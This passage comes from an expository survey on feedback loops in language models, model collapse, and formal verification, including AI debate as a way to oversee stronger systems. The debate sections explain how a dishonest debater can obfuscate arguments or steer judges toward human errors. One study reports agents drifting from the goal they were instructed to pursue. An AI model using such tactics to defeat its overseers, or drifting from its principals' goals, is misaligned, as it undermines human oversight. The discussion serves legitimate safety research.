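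Tacheny doesn't claim convergence in the limit, or rule out that the negation loop would eventually settle. The rewriting loop stayed in a region but kept making small changes, so it didn't reach a fixed point. The experiment could not test for a contraction, because that requires comparing runs from different starting sentences and it used only one.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at wording instead of meaning. They had several models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini described the filibuster as a "safeguard", then as a "protection", then as a "safeguard" again. On a scale where 1 means every paraphrase exactly matches the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The pattern persisted when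 the researchers alternated between prompts or models.

These results are compatible with Tacheny's, because the meaning can stay much the same while the wording alternates. But a loop that alternates between two texts is not a contraction of the wording, because if F turns x into y and y into x, the distance between them never shrinks.

A loop can also settle down in a weaker sense. If the temperature is above 0 and the texts have a maximum length, the probability of each text approaches a long-run value, as in the chains that Zekri and colleagues studied. This applies to the negation loop too, although its sentences keep changing. But the convergence may take far too long to matter.

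### Long conversations and long jobs

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open-weight models moved away from a reference model, GPT-4.1, during a conversation. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 if two models give the same probability to every next token, and positive otherwise. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. The divergence fluctuated over the eight turns but did not keep growing. It also stayed fairly level when the models played customers in τ-bench. Reminding them of their goal in that task reduced the divergence by 6% to 12%.

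Dongre and colleagues explain this with a bound like the one above, and they too assume the contraction. They looked for a pull toward a stable level by fitting the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ,

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. They treat any negative b as evidence of such a pull. But the line implies Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)·Dₜ, which is a contraction only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.444, so a deviation from the stable level would switch sign and grow by 44% each turn.

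The other five fits gave values of b between −1.432 and −0.957. A value near −1 means that the divergence at one turn hardly helps predict the divergence at the next. Random variation around a constant level would produce this without anything correcting the errors. In such short conversations, even a random walk tends to give a negative b. The study therefore shows that drift stayed limited for a few turns, but is weak evidence about long conversations.

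The level at which drift settles matters too. Without reminders, the fitted levels were about 15 and 20 for the two Llama models, and only about 2 for GPT-4.1 itself. Reminders lowered the level for the smaller Llama model but slightly raised it for the larger one.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome can depend on the starting point. Their agents managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, but also received messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted toward the emissions goal, while a group of mostly 2025 models hardly drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the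 original goal.

A contraction would have brought the two kinds of run closer together. Qwen and Gemini instead behaved more like the balancing device, which recovers only if it starts close enough to its target.

An agent can also be stable without being useful. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after they have found the key information.

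### When a loop should not contract

Some tasks require a loop to preserve information, and a contraction would destroy it by making different documents more alike. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. A model made an edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and then reversed it in a new session. A perfect model would have returned the original document after ten of these round trips.

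On average, the models lost or corrupted half of the content. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. Results after one round trip were a poor predictor of results after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after one, but after ten GPT-5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss.

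A perfect round trip returns every document unchanged, including a damaged one, so α = 1. If the model deletes a ledger entry, later sessions can't restore it, and such losses add up. But Gemini's losses slowed, with no further drop in the tenth round trip. This may be because the test reuses its edits, and content that has survived an edit once will probably survive it again. The orchestrator could keep the original and compare each new version with it.

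### Small controllers with a proof

Researchers can prove stability for some neural networks, but only small ones that control simple machines. A common method trains two networks together. One, the controller, turns measurements such as position and speed into a command. The other is a candidate for the Lyapunov function V. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove that V falls at every step. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) points out that this must hold over a whole continuous region, so high accuracy on test points is not enough.

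A verifier can handle infinitely many states by dividing the region into boxes. For the balancing device, take all x from 1 to 1.5. V is at least 1 before the step and at most 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 after it, so these bounds don't show that V falls. Splitting the box solves this:

- From 1 to 1.25, V is at least 1 before the step and at most 0.875 after it.
- From 1.25 to 1.5, V is at least 1.25 before the step and at most 1.05 after it.

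The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of measurements. Cutting each measurement's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two measurements and a trillion for six. Verifiers save work by splitting only where necessary.

A box that contains the target always fails this test, because V is 0 at the target and can't fall any further, so the proof needs a separate argument for states near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives both parts of the proof for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, in a system with three state variables. The solver dReal verified the conditions on V over a region of states. Near the target, the paper uses a linear approximation, in which small deviations die away roughly as e^(−7.5t) or faster.

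A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state is six numbers, for position, tilt and their rates of change. To make verification easier, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that imitates them. A proof then applies to the network, and extending it to the drone still requires a bound on how much the drone's motion differs from the network's predictions.

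*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) designs the network for V so that V is automatically positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. The method can also enlarge the proven region without retraining, but the paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

### A language model that only sets parameters

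Verifying a large language model in this way is far beyond current methods. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys a design that doesn't require it. A fast controller with its own stability proof runs the machine, and the language model only sets the controller's parameters, such as its target or how strongly it corrects errors. The controller may act every few milliseconds and the language model every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps its old parameters.

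The balancing device shows how this can work. Let the language model choose a number θ, so that the controller tries to subtract θx instead of 0.5x, and let the orchestrator reject any θ outside the range from 0.4 to 2. As before, V = |x| falls at every step while |x| is below 5:

- If the motor is strong enough for the correction, the next error is (1.2 − θ)x, which is at most 0.8 times as large as x.
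- Otherwise, the motor makes its maximum correction of 1. For positive x, this happens only when x is above 0.5, and the next error, 1.2x − 1, is then smaller than x in size.

In this proof, the language model is an arbitrary oracle, so θ may change at every step. The proof works because the same V falls for every permitted θ. Checking each permitted setting separately may not be enough, because in machines with several state variables, switching between two controllers that are each stable can make the machine unstable.

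Du and Chan's general version treats the language model's error as a disturbance. If the parameters are off by δ, and this changes the controller's command by at most L·|δ|, then an input-to-state stable machine stays within a distance of its target that depends on the size of the errors. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions have to be established for each system.

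The hardest assumption is the limit on the language model's errors, which Du and Chan consider the field's most important open theoretical problem. Their template assumes only that large errors are unlikely. But if the balancing device is at x = 4.5, a single full-strength command in the wrong direction takes it to 6.4, and it never recovers. A fixed range of permitted parameters, like the one for θ, can rule out such errors. Another option is a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous command with the closest safe one.

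In the systems Du and Chan survey, the guarantees get weaker as the language model controls the motors more directly. LanguageMPC uses a language model to adjust the parameters of a driving controller, whereas RT-2 outputs robot actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan found almost no stability proofs for complete systems that include a language model. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the model had chosen the right target, so a robot could come to a stable stop in the wrong room.

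### Training on generated data

Repeated training on generated data is also a loop, but the state is the model itself. In each round, the current model generates data and developers train the next model on it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can deteriorate badly over several rounds, an effect known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the outcome is different if developers keep the earlier data, including the real data, and add to it.

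To see why, suppose the model is just an estimate of people's average height. The first generation's estimate is the average height of n real people, and its random error has variance v. Each later generation's estimate is the average of n artificial heights, drawn around the previous estimate with the correct spread.

If the new data replace the old, each estimate equals the previous one plus a new random error. Earlier errors carry over in full, so α = 1, and the variance after t generations is t·v.

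If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the total, so its random error changes the estimate by only 1/t as much. This adds v/t² to the variance, which gives

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6)·v ≈ 1.64v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor, π²/6, for linear regression. Old errors still don't shrink, but new ones get smaller quickly enough that the total stays bounded.

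Developers can also add new real data. If real data make up a share r of each generation's data and the previous model supplies the rest, the old error is multiplied by 1 − r each time. This is a contraction, so the variance stays below v/(1 − (1 − r)²).

| Training data for each new model | Variance after 100 generations | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 100v | no limit |
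| All data so far | 1.63v | 1.64v |
| 10% new real data, 90% from the previous model | 5.3v | 5.3v |
| 1% new real data, 99% from the previous model | 44v | 50v |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly concludes that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In this example, 1% creates a bound, but the bound is rather loose.

Generated data can also lose variety. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the frequencies in its data, that model gives the outcome a probability of 0, and no later generation can recover it. When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, such a loop eventually settles on a model that always produces the same outcome.

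Later work has questioned how far accumulation helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that, besides limited samples, errors can arise because a model cannot represent the true distribution or because training does not find the best version of the model. These errors may go in the same direction in every generation. If each generation overestimates the average height of its data by b, accumulation leads to a total error of b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) after t generations. This is only about 5b after 100 generations, but it grows without limit. With a share r of new real data in each generation, the error would stay below b/r. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites both a study in which the error leveled off under a form of accumulation and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse.

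Researchers also define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulating data does not prevent collapse in the height example. After 100 generations the variance is 1.63v, whereas the same number of real measurements would give 0.01v.

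*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the height example, if 0.1% of the data come from a source that is off by b, the estimate's error levels off at b/1,000 as data are added, instead of shrinking to zero or growing. The paper also cites the criticism that many of the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic training setups. Discarding all real data after the first generation would be one such setup.

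## Can a weak checker verify the answers of a stronger system?

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand may require trying more than 20 divisors, but confirming that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

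The two factors are a certificate, a text that lets a checker quickly confirm a claim, here that 8,051 is not prime. The checker doesn't need to know where the factors came from, because the multiplication would be just as convincing if a language model that is usually wrong had supplied them.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP as a conversation between a prover, which may need exponential time to find the certificate, and a verifier, which works in polynomial time. The prover sends the certificate in a single message, and the verifier cannot ask questions about it.

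### Claims without a short certificate

For many claims, the only known short certificates are ones that show the claim is false. Suppose a delivery company's software returns a route through 500 towns as the shortest one. A shorter route would disprove this, but no known kind of short certificate would prove it in every case.

Safety claims have the same asymmetry. A four-state path exposed the refund agent's faulty guard, but the claim that no run ever overspends covers every path. For the correct guard, the inductive invariant is a short certificate, since a checker only has to check the six cases. But checking finite systems is PSPACE-hard in general, and most computer scientists doubt that every safe system has a short certificate.

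### Asking the prover questions

A verifier can confirm more claims if it can ask questions and toss coins. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced this idea, the interactive proof, in 1985. It has two requirements:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, usually with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability greater than s, the soundness error.

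The prover in the soundness requirement is an arbitrary oracle. It may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works.

One well-known protocol, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, shows that two networks have different layouts. Suppose each network has 1,000 computers, and the claim is that no renumbering of the computers turns one network's list of cables into the other's. If the claim is false, the renumbering itself is a certificate. If it is true, nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of networks. Each round of the protocol goes like this:

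1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, renumbers its computers at random, and sends the new list of cables to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the network it thinks the list came from.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong.

If the layouts differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which network the list came from. If they are the same, the list is equally likely to have come from either one, so any prover has a 50% chance of being right in each round. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The coin tosses must stay secret, because a prover that knew them could answer correctly every time.

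In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include finite-state model checking when the model has a compact description. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively. The verifier's work stays small, but the honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

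### A proof of 17 million lines

Proof assistants such as Lean are the strictest kind of checker. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel uses no randomness, so its soundness error is zero if it has no bugs and Lean's logic is consistent. Lean's chief architect notes in a talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), that people can also export proofs and check them with other programs.

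In the talk's software example, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library, from C into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and every file under one gigabyte, but not how much smaller the compressed file is.

A much larger example came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Under this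 statement, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1, where the function has no natural value, nor one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

The proof has 17 million lines. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after checking four things:

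- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The theorem in the code is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them, which rules out a proof of some easier statement with the same name.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

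Together, these checks established that Mathlib's statement follows from Lean's axioms. Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or understand the argument. The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not have interfered with them.

Some trust is still necessary, and because of Löb's theorem the grounds for it must come from outside Lean. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This proof assumes set theory, so a reader who accepts set theory, as nearly all mathematicians do, has good reason to accept the result. People also have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. The check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and the communities expect mathematicians to work that out from the proof.

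### Models that prove their own answers

A user who knows that a model answers 99% of questions correctly still can't tell whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training the model to answer and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β, averaged over a chosen distribution of questions. If the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s (its soundness error), the model must be right with probability at least β − s.

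The model's success rate is an average over questions, but soundness holds for every question. A user can therefore rely on any answer the verifier accepts, even if the model rarely produces a valid proof.

Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the certificate consists of the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that

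4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. The soundness error is therefore zero.

They trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
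| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After ordinary proof training, there were nearly 39% of questions that the model answered correctly but without a valid proof. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted one of its own attempts. This training roughly doubled the acceptance rate of a model that started at about 40%, but it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods.

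The models did best when shown the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof. They also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, though for a problem that Euclid's algorithm already solves quickly. Each new skill would need its own verifier and, with the current method, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues also proved that training on accepted proofs works, but their theorem assumes that the model's rate of agreement with those proofs is a concave function of its parameters. This assumption is unlikely to hold for a real neural network.

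### When the answer depends on human judgement

No program can define precisely what makes a legal contract acceptable, so a formal model can treat the person who judges the contract as a yes-or-no oracle. Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to this setting, because its proof requires a full mathematical description of the computation.

Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that a lawyer would approve every one. If one clause is bad, a verifier that asks the lawyer about 50 random clauses has a 5% chance of finding it. The AI can't usefully prove anything about the other 950, because only the lawyer's opinion determines whether a clause is acceptable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan used similar reasoning in 2025 to prove that no efficient interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle, which is the lawyer's role in this example.

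Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found an exception for computations that are ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. For example, an AI might report the answers of 1,000 customers and claim that most were satisfied. If the claim could be false only when more than 5% of the reported answers were wrong, 90 random checks would expose a false claim with a probability of about 99%. Their full protocols also handle questions that depend on earlier answers. In one of them, the AI first sends checksums of all its questions and answers, so that it can't adapt them to the checks later.

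Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can sometimes create robustness. But a contract is not robust if a single bad clause can ruin it, and asking more people about each clause doesn't change that.

### A second AI as the opponent

If another AI can find the bad clause, the verifier needs to ask the lawyer only one question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this approach in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), with two AI systems arguing for opposite answers and a human judging the debate. They proved that debates with polynomially many rounds can settle every problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the computation uses an oracle.

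Suppose, for example, the claim is that the first player in a board game can force a win within 100 moves. One debater plays first and the other replies, and the judge only has to recognize who has won at the end. The first debater can force a win exactly when the claim is true, even though the full tree of possible games is far too large to check. But the honest debater has to find the winning moves, which may be beyond any real AI.

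Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing. In their model, both debaters and the verifier can consult an oracle that represents human judgement. The honest debater must win while working for a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They proved that if a computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, there is a debate in which:

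- the honest debater needs about T log T steps;
- the verifier needs about S log T steps;
- the verifier asks the human a constant number of questions, however large T is.

One way to get a bound like this is to halve the disputed part repeatedly. Suppose an AI has reviewed a contract in 1,048,576 small steps, some of which ask for a human opinion. It states what its memory contained halfway through. The opponent, which has repeated the work, says which half contains a mistake. After 20 halvings one step is left, and the verifier checks it with at most one question to the human. If the review was correct, the check will succeed whichever step the opponent chooses.

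The human's answers may also be random, as long as each is independent of the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their main theorem for this case in Lean.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the bits of the debate that the judge has to read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, this number must grow at least in proportion to log n, even if the judge can make random choices. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20.

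In the proposed use of doubly-efficient debate, people answer the verifier's questions only during training. After training, the first model's answer stands unless the second model points out a flaw, so the result depends on whether the second model has learned to find flaws.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to work through the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge every step. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this requirement. One AI splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge, so nobody has to write out the rest of the argument.

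Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a claim so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of N. One of these ten claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the honest debater can only guess which interval to dispute. After every guess, the opponent divides that interval into ten smaller ones. The chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

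The judge could run the same test here, but many questions have no such shortcut. People who tried recursive debate also ran into what researchers call obfuscated arguments.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the second AI's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The first AI, the prover, then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains points equal to the size of the error. Otherwise it loses that many.

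In the example of N, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each claim has a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the 90% estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, for an expected gain of zero. The prover also scores for agreeing with the estimator's initial verdict on N, so it would have scored higher by reporting that N is not prime.

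Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always match the prover in this way, on average over the questions, if it uses more computing than the prover. The required computing grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for q = 10 and about 10⁸⁹ for q = 99, so each claim has to be split into only a few smaller ones.

### Arguments that depend on every detail

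An honest prover faces the opposite problem, because an estimator could assign a small probability of error to many claims at once. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose a prover says that 66 of 99 studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. About a quarter of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is about 4. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps being right, ρ is 1,000, because a single mistake is enough to overturn it.

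The theorem protects against dishonest provers even when their arguments are unstable. But an honest prover that can only find an unstable argument will probably lose, so the protocol tends to err by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where the argument usually depends on every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

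An error in an early version of their own main theorem shows why machine-checked proofs can help. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used the overall probability of each answer. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

The same three researchers then developed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, the second AI picks a claim at random. If most of the 99 studies do not support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one more than a quarter of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per split, or 1/ρᵈ after d splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates do so with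 probability 99%. Checking everything would require human judgments on 99³ = 970,299 claims.

If the prover instead says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study could reverse the result. The second AI may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses even if it is right.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement purely as an oracle. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to check the claim reliably. Doing much better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

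### When the judge is wrong

These theorems define the right answer as the one that follows from the oracle's answers, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of clause, the "honest" debater is the one that shares their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their prover-estimator protocol leaves open.

Occasional human errors can also make an honest prover fail. In the example with 293 debates, each one ends with a question to a human, and the prover must win them all. If the human is wrong 1% of the time, independently, an honest prover has a 95% chance of losing at least one debate. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 0.3%, but only if their mistakes are independent.

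A dishonest debater may also be able to steer the debate toward questions that people get wrong. Suppose the human would misjudge only one in 10,000 of the roughly one million steps in the contract review. An opponent that could predict one of those 100 or so steps could defeat a correct review every time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person as a verifier who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often, in each round, a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a person runs the network protocol by hand and gets one round in 20 wrong. If they required 20 correct replies in a row, they would reject 64% of true claims. If they required at least 16 correct replies out of 20, they would accept 99.7% of true claims and at most about 2% of false ones. This calculation too assumes that mistakes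 are independent, and anyone applying the model has to supply the error rates for their own case.

Experiments with human and AI judges give some support to debate. The same paper summarizes several that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

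*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped as a source of training rewards. In its setup, a weaker model judges a stronger model's answer after reading a critic's argument. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

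The proofs also don't show that training will produce good debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes earlier theory for leaving out learning. The earlier theorems show that a winning honest strategy exists, but a model has to learn that strategy from a limited number of judged debates.

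## Does the formal model match the real software and the world?

Lean can confirm that the refund agent's $100 limit follows from the definition of M. A correct proof can still fail to protect the shop, though, because of three possible mismatches:

- The code may differ from the model. For example, the program may retry failed payments in a way that the tuple leaves out.
- The specification may differ from what people intended. The shop wanted a limit per customer, but the theorem limits refunds per chat.
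- The modeled environment may differ from the real one. The identity service may say yes to a stranger.

A formal proof can close the first gap, at least down to a model of the chip. Closing the other two requires someone to compare a formal text with something that isn't formal.

### Refinement

A refinement proof shows that the real program behaves only in ways the model allows. For example, a model might have two states, *owed* and *paid*. From *owed*, the system sends the customer $60 and moves to *paid*, where it sends nothing. The customer never gets more than $60 in this model, and a refinement proof would show that the same is true of the real program.

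The real program calls a payment service over the internet. Sometimes the service sends the money but its reply gets lost. The program then assumes that the call failed, stays in owed and tries again:

| Call | Program's state afterwards | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| First, reply lost | owed | $60 |
| Second, reply arrives | paid | $60 |

The customer receives $120. The theorem about the model is still true, but the model has no error path.

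To prove refinement, one picks a mapping f from the program's states to the model's states and checks two conditions:

- The program's start state maps to the model's start state.
- Whenever the program can go from c to c′, the model can go from f(c) to f(c′) with the same payment. If the program's step sends nothing, f(c) and f(c′) may also be the same state.

By induction, every run of the program then matches a run of the model, so any safety property of the payments that holds for the model also holds for the program. In the example, the check fails at the first call because the program sends $60 and stays in the owed state, and the model has no such step.

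A developer could add the missing step to the model, and a model checker would then find the double payment. To fix the program, the developer could number each refund and have the service ignore numbers it has already paid. The mapping must then use the service's records instead of the program's state, counting the system as paid once the service has recorded the number. If the reply is lost, the system still moves from owed to paid, which the model allows, and the retry sends no more money.

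A program that never pays anyone also refines this model, since it does nothing the model forbids. Liveness properties need a separate argument.

### What the proof of seL4 took

The best-known refinement proof is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that, for every input, about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C.

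Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, used two specifications. The abstract one described what each kernel operation does, and the detailed one added the data structures and algorithms. They proved that the C code refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. If the C code had contained an error path that the specifications ruled out, the proof would have failed.

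The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. But *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert have had bugs despite extensive expert review. A refinement proof can't rule out mistakes in its assumptions, in the specification, or in code it doesn't cover.

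### Sixteen fixes from a model of the code

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported an experiment on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus recount that he had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order).

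A developer can check each of these bugs in the code without trusting the formal model. The theorems, however, are about Claude's reading of the SDK, which might leave out an error path or wrongly assume that one function never starts while another is still running. Lean would accept the proofs even if the reading contained such a mistake. The experiment therefore found real bugs but didn't show that the SDK is correct, or even that no similar bugs remain.

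Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, recommend translating the code mechanically, by rules based on an exact definition of the programming language. People can then prove the rules correct, as the developers of CompCert did for a C compiler. If a rule is wrong, fixing it corrects every translation that used it, whereas people have to find and fix a language model's mistakes case by case.

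An easier option is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This would expose the double payment above only if the tests included lost replies.

### How closely AI-written models follow the code

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark for this first gap. An AI receives the source code of one of 11 real systems and writes a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark then checks four things:

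- whether the syntax is valid;
- whether the model runs;
- whether the model conforms to the code;
- whether it satisfies the invariants expected of the system.

To measure conformance, the researchers record real runs of the system and test whether the model allows what happened.

Four language models from 2025 did well on a lock with 213 lines of code but badly on the 2,159-line part of the database Etcd that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. When they worked directly from the Etcd source code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance test, and it scored about 8%.

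The benchmark's developers reran it with newer models and reported the results in *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, written for SIGOPS, a professional group on operating systems. Leading models had nearly perfect scores on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Many seemed to rely on textbook knowledge. For instance, when the developers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, it essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

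Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, contained two typical mistakes:

- When a server changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote with the new one. The model kept both, so a later count could include a vote that no longer existed.
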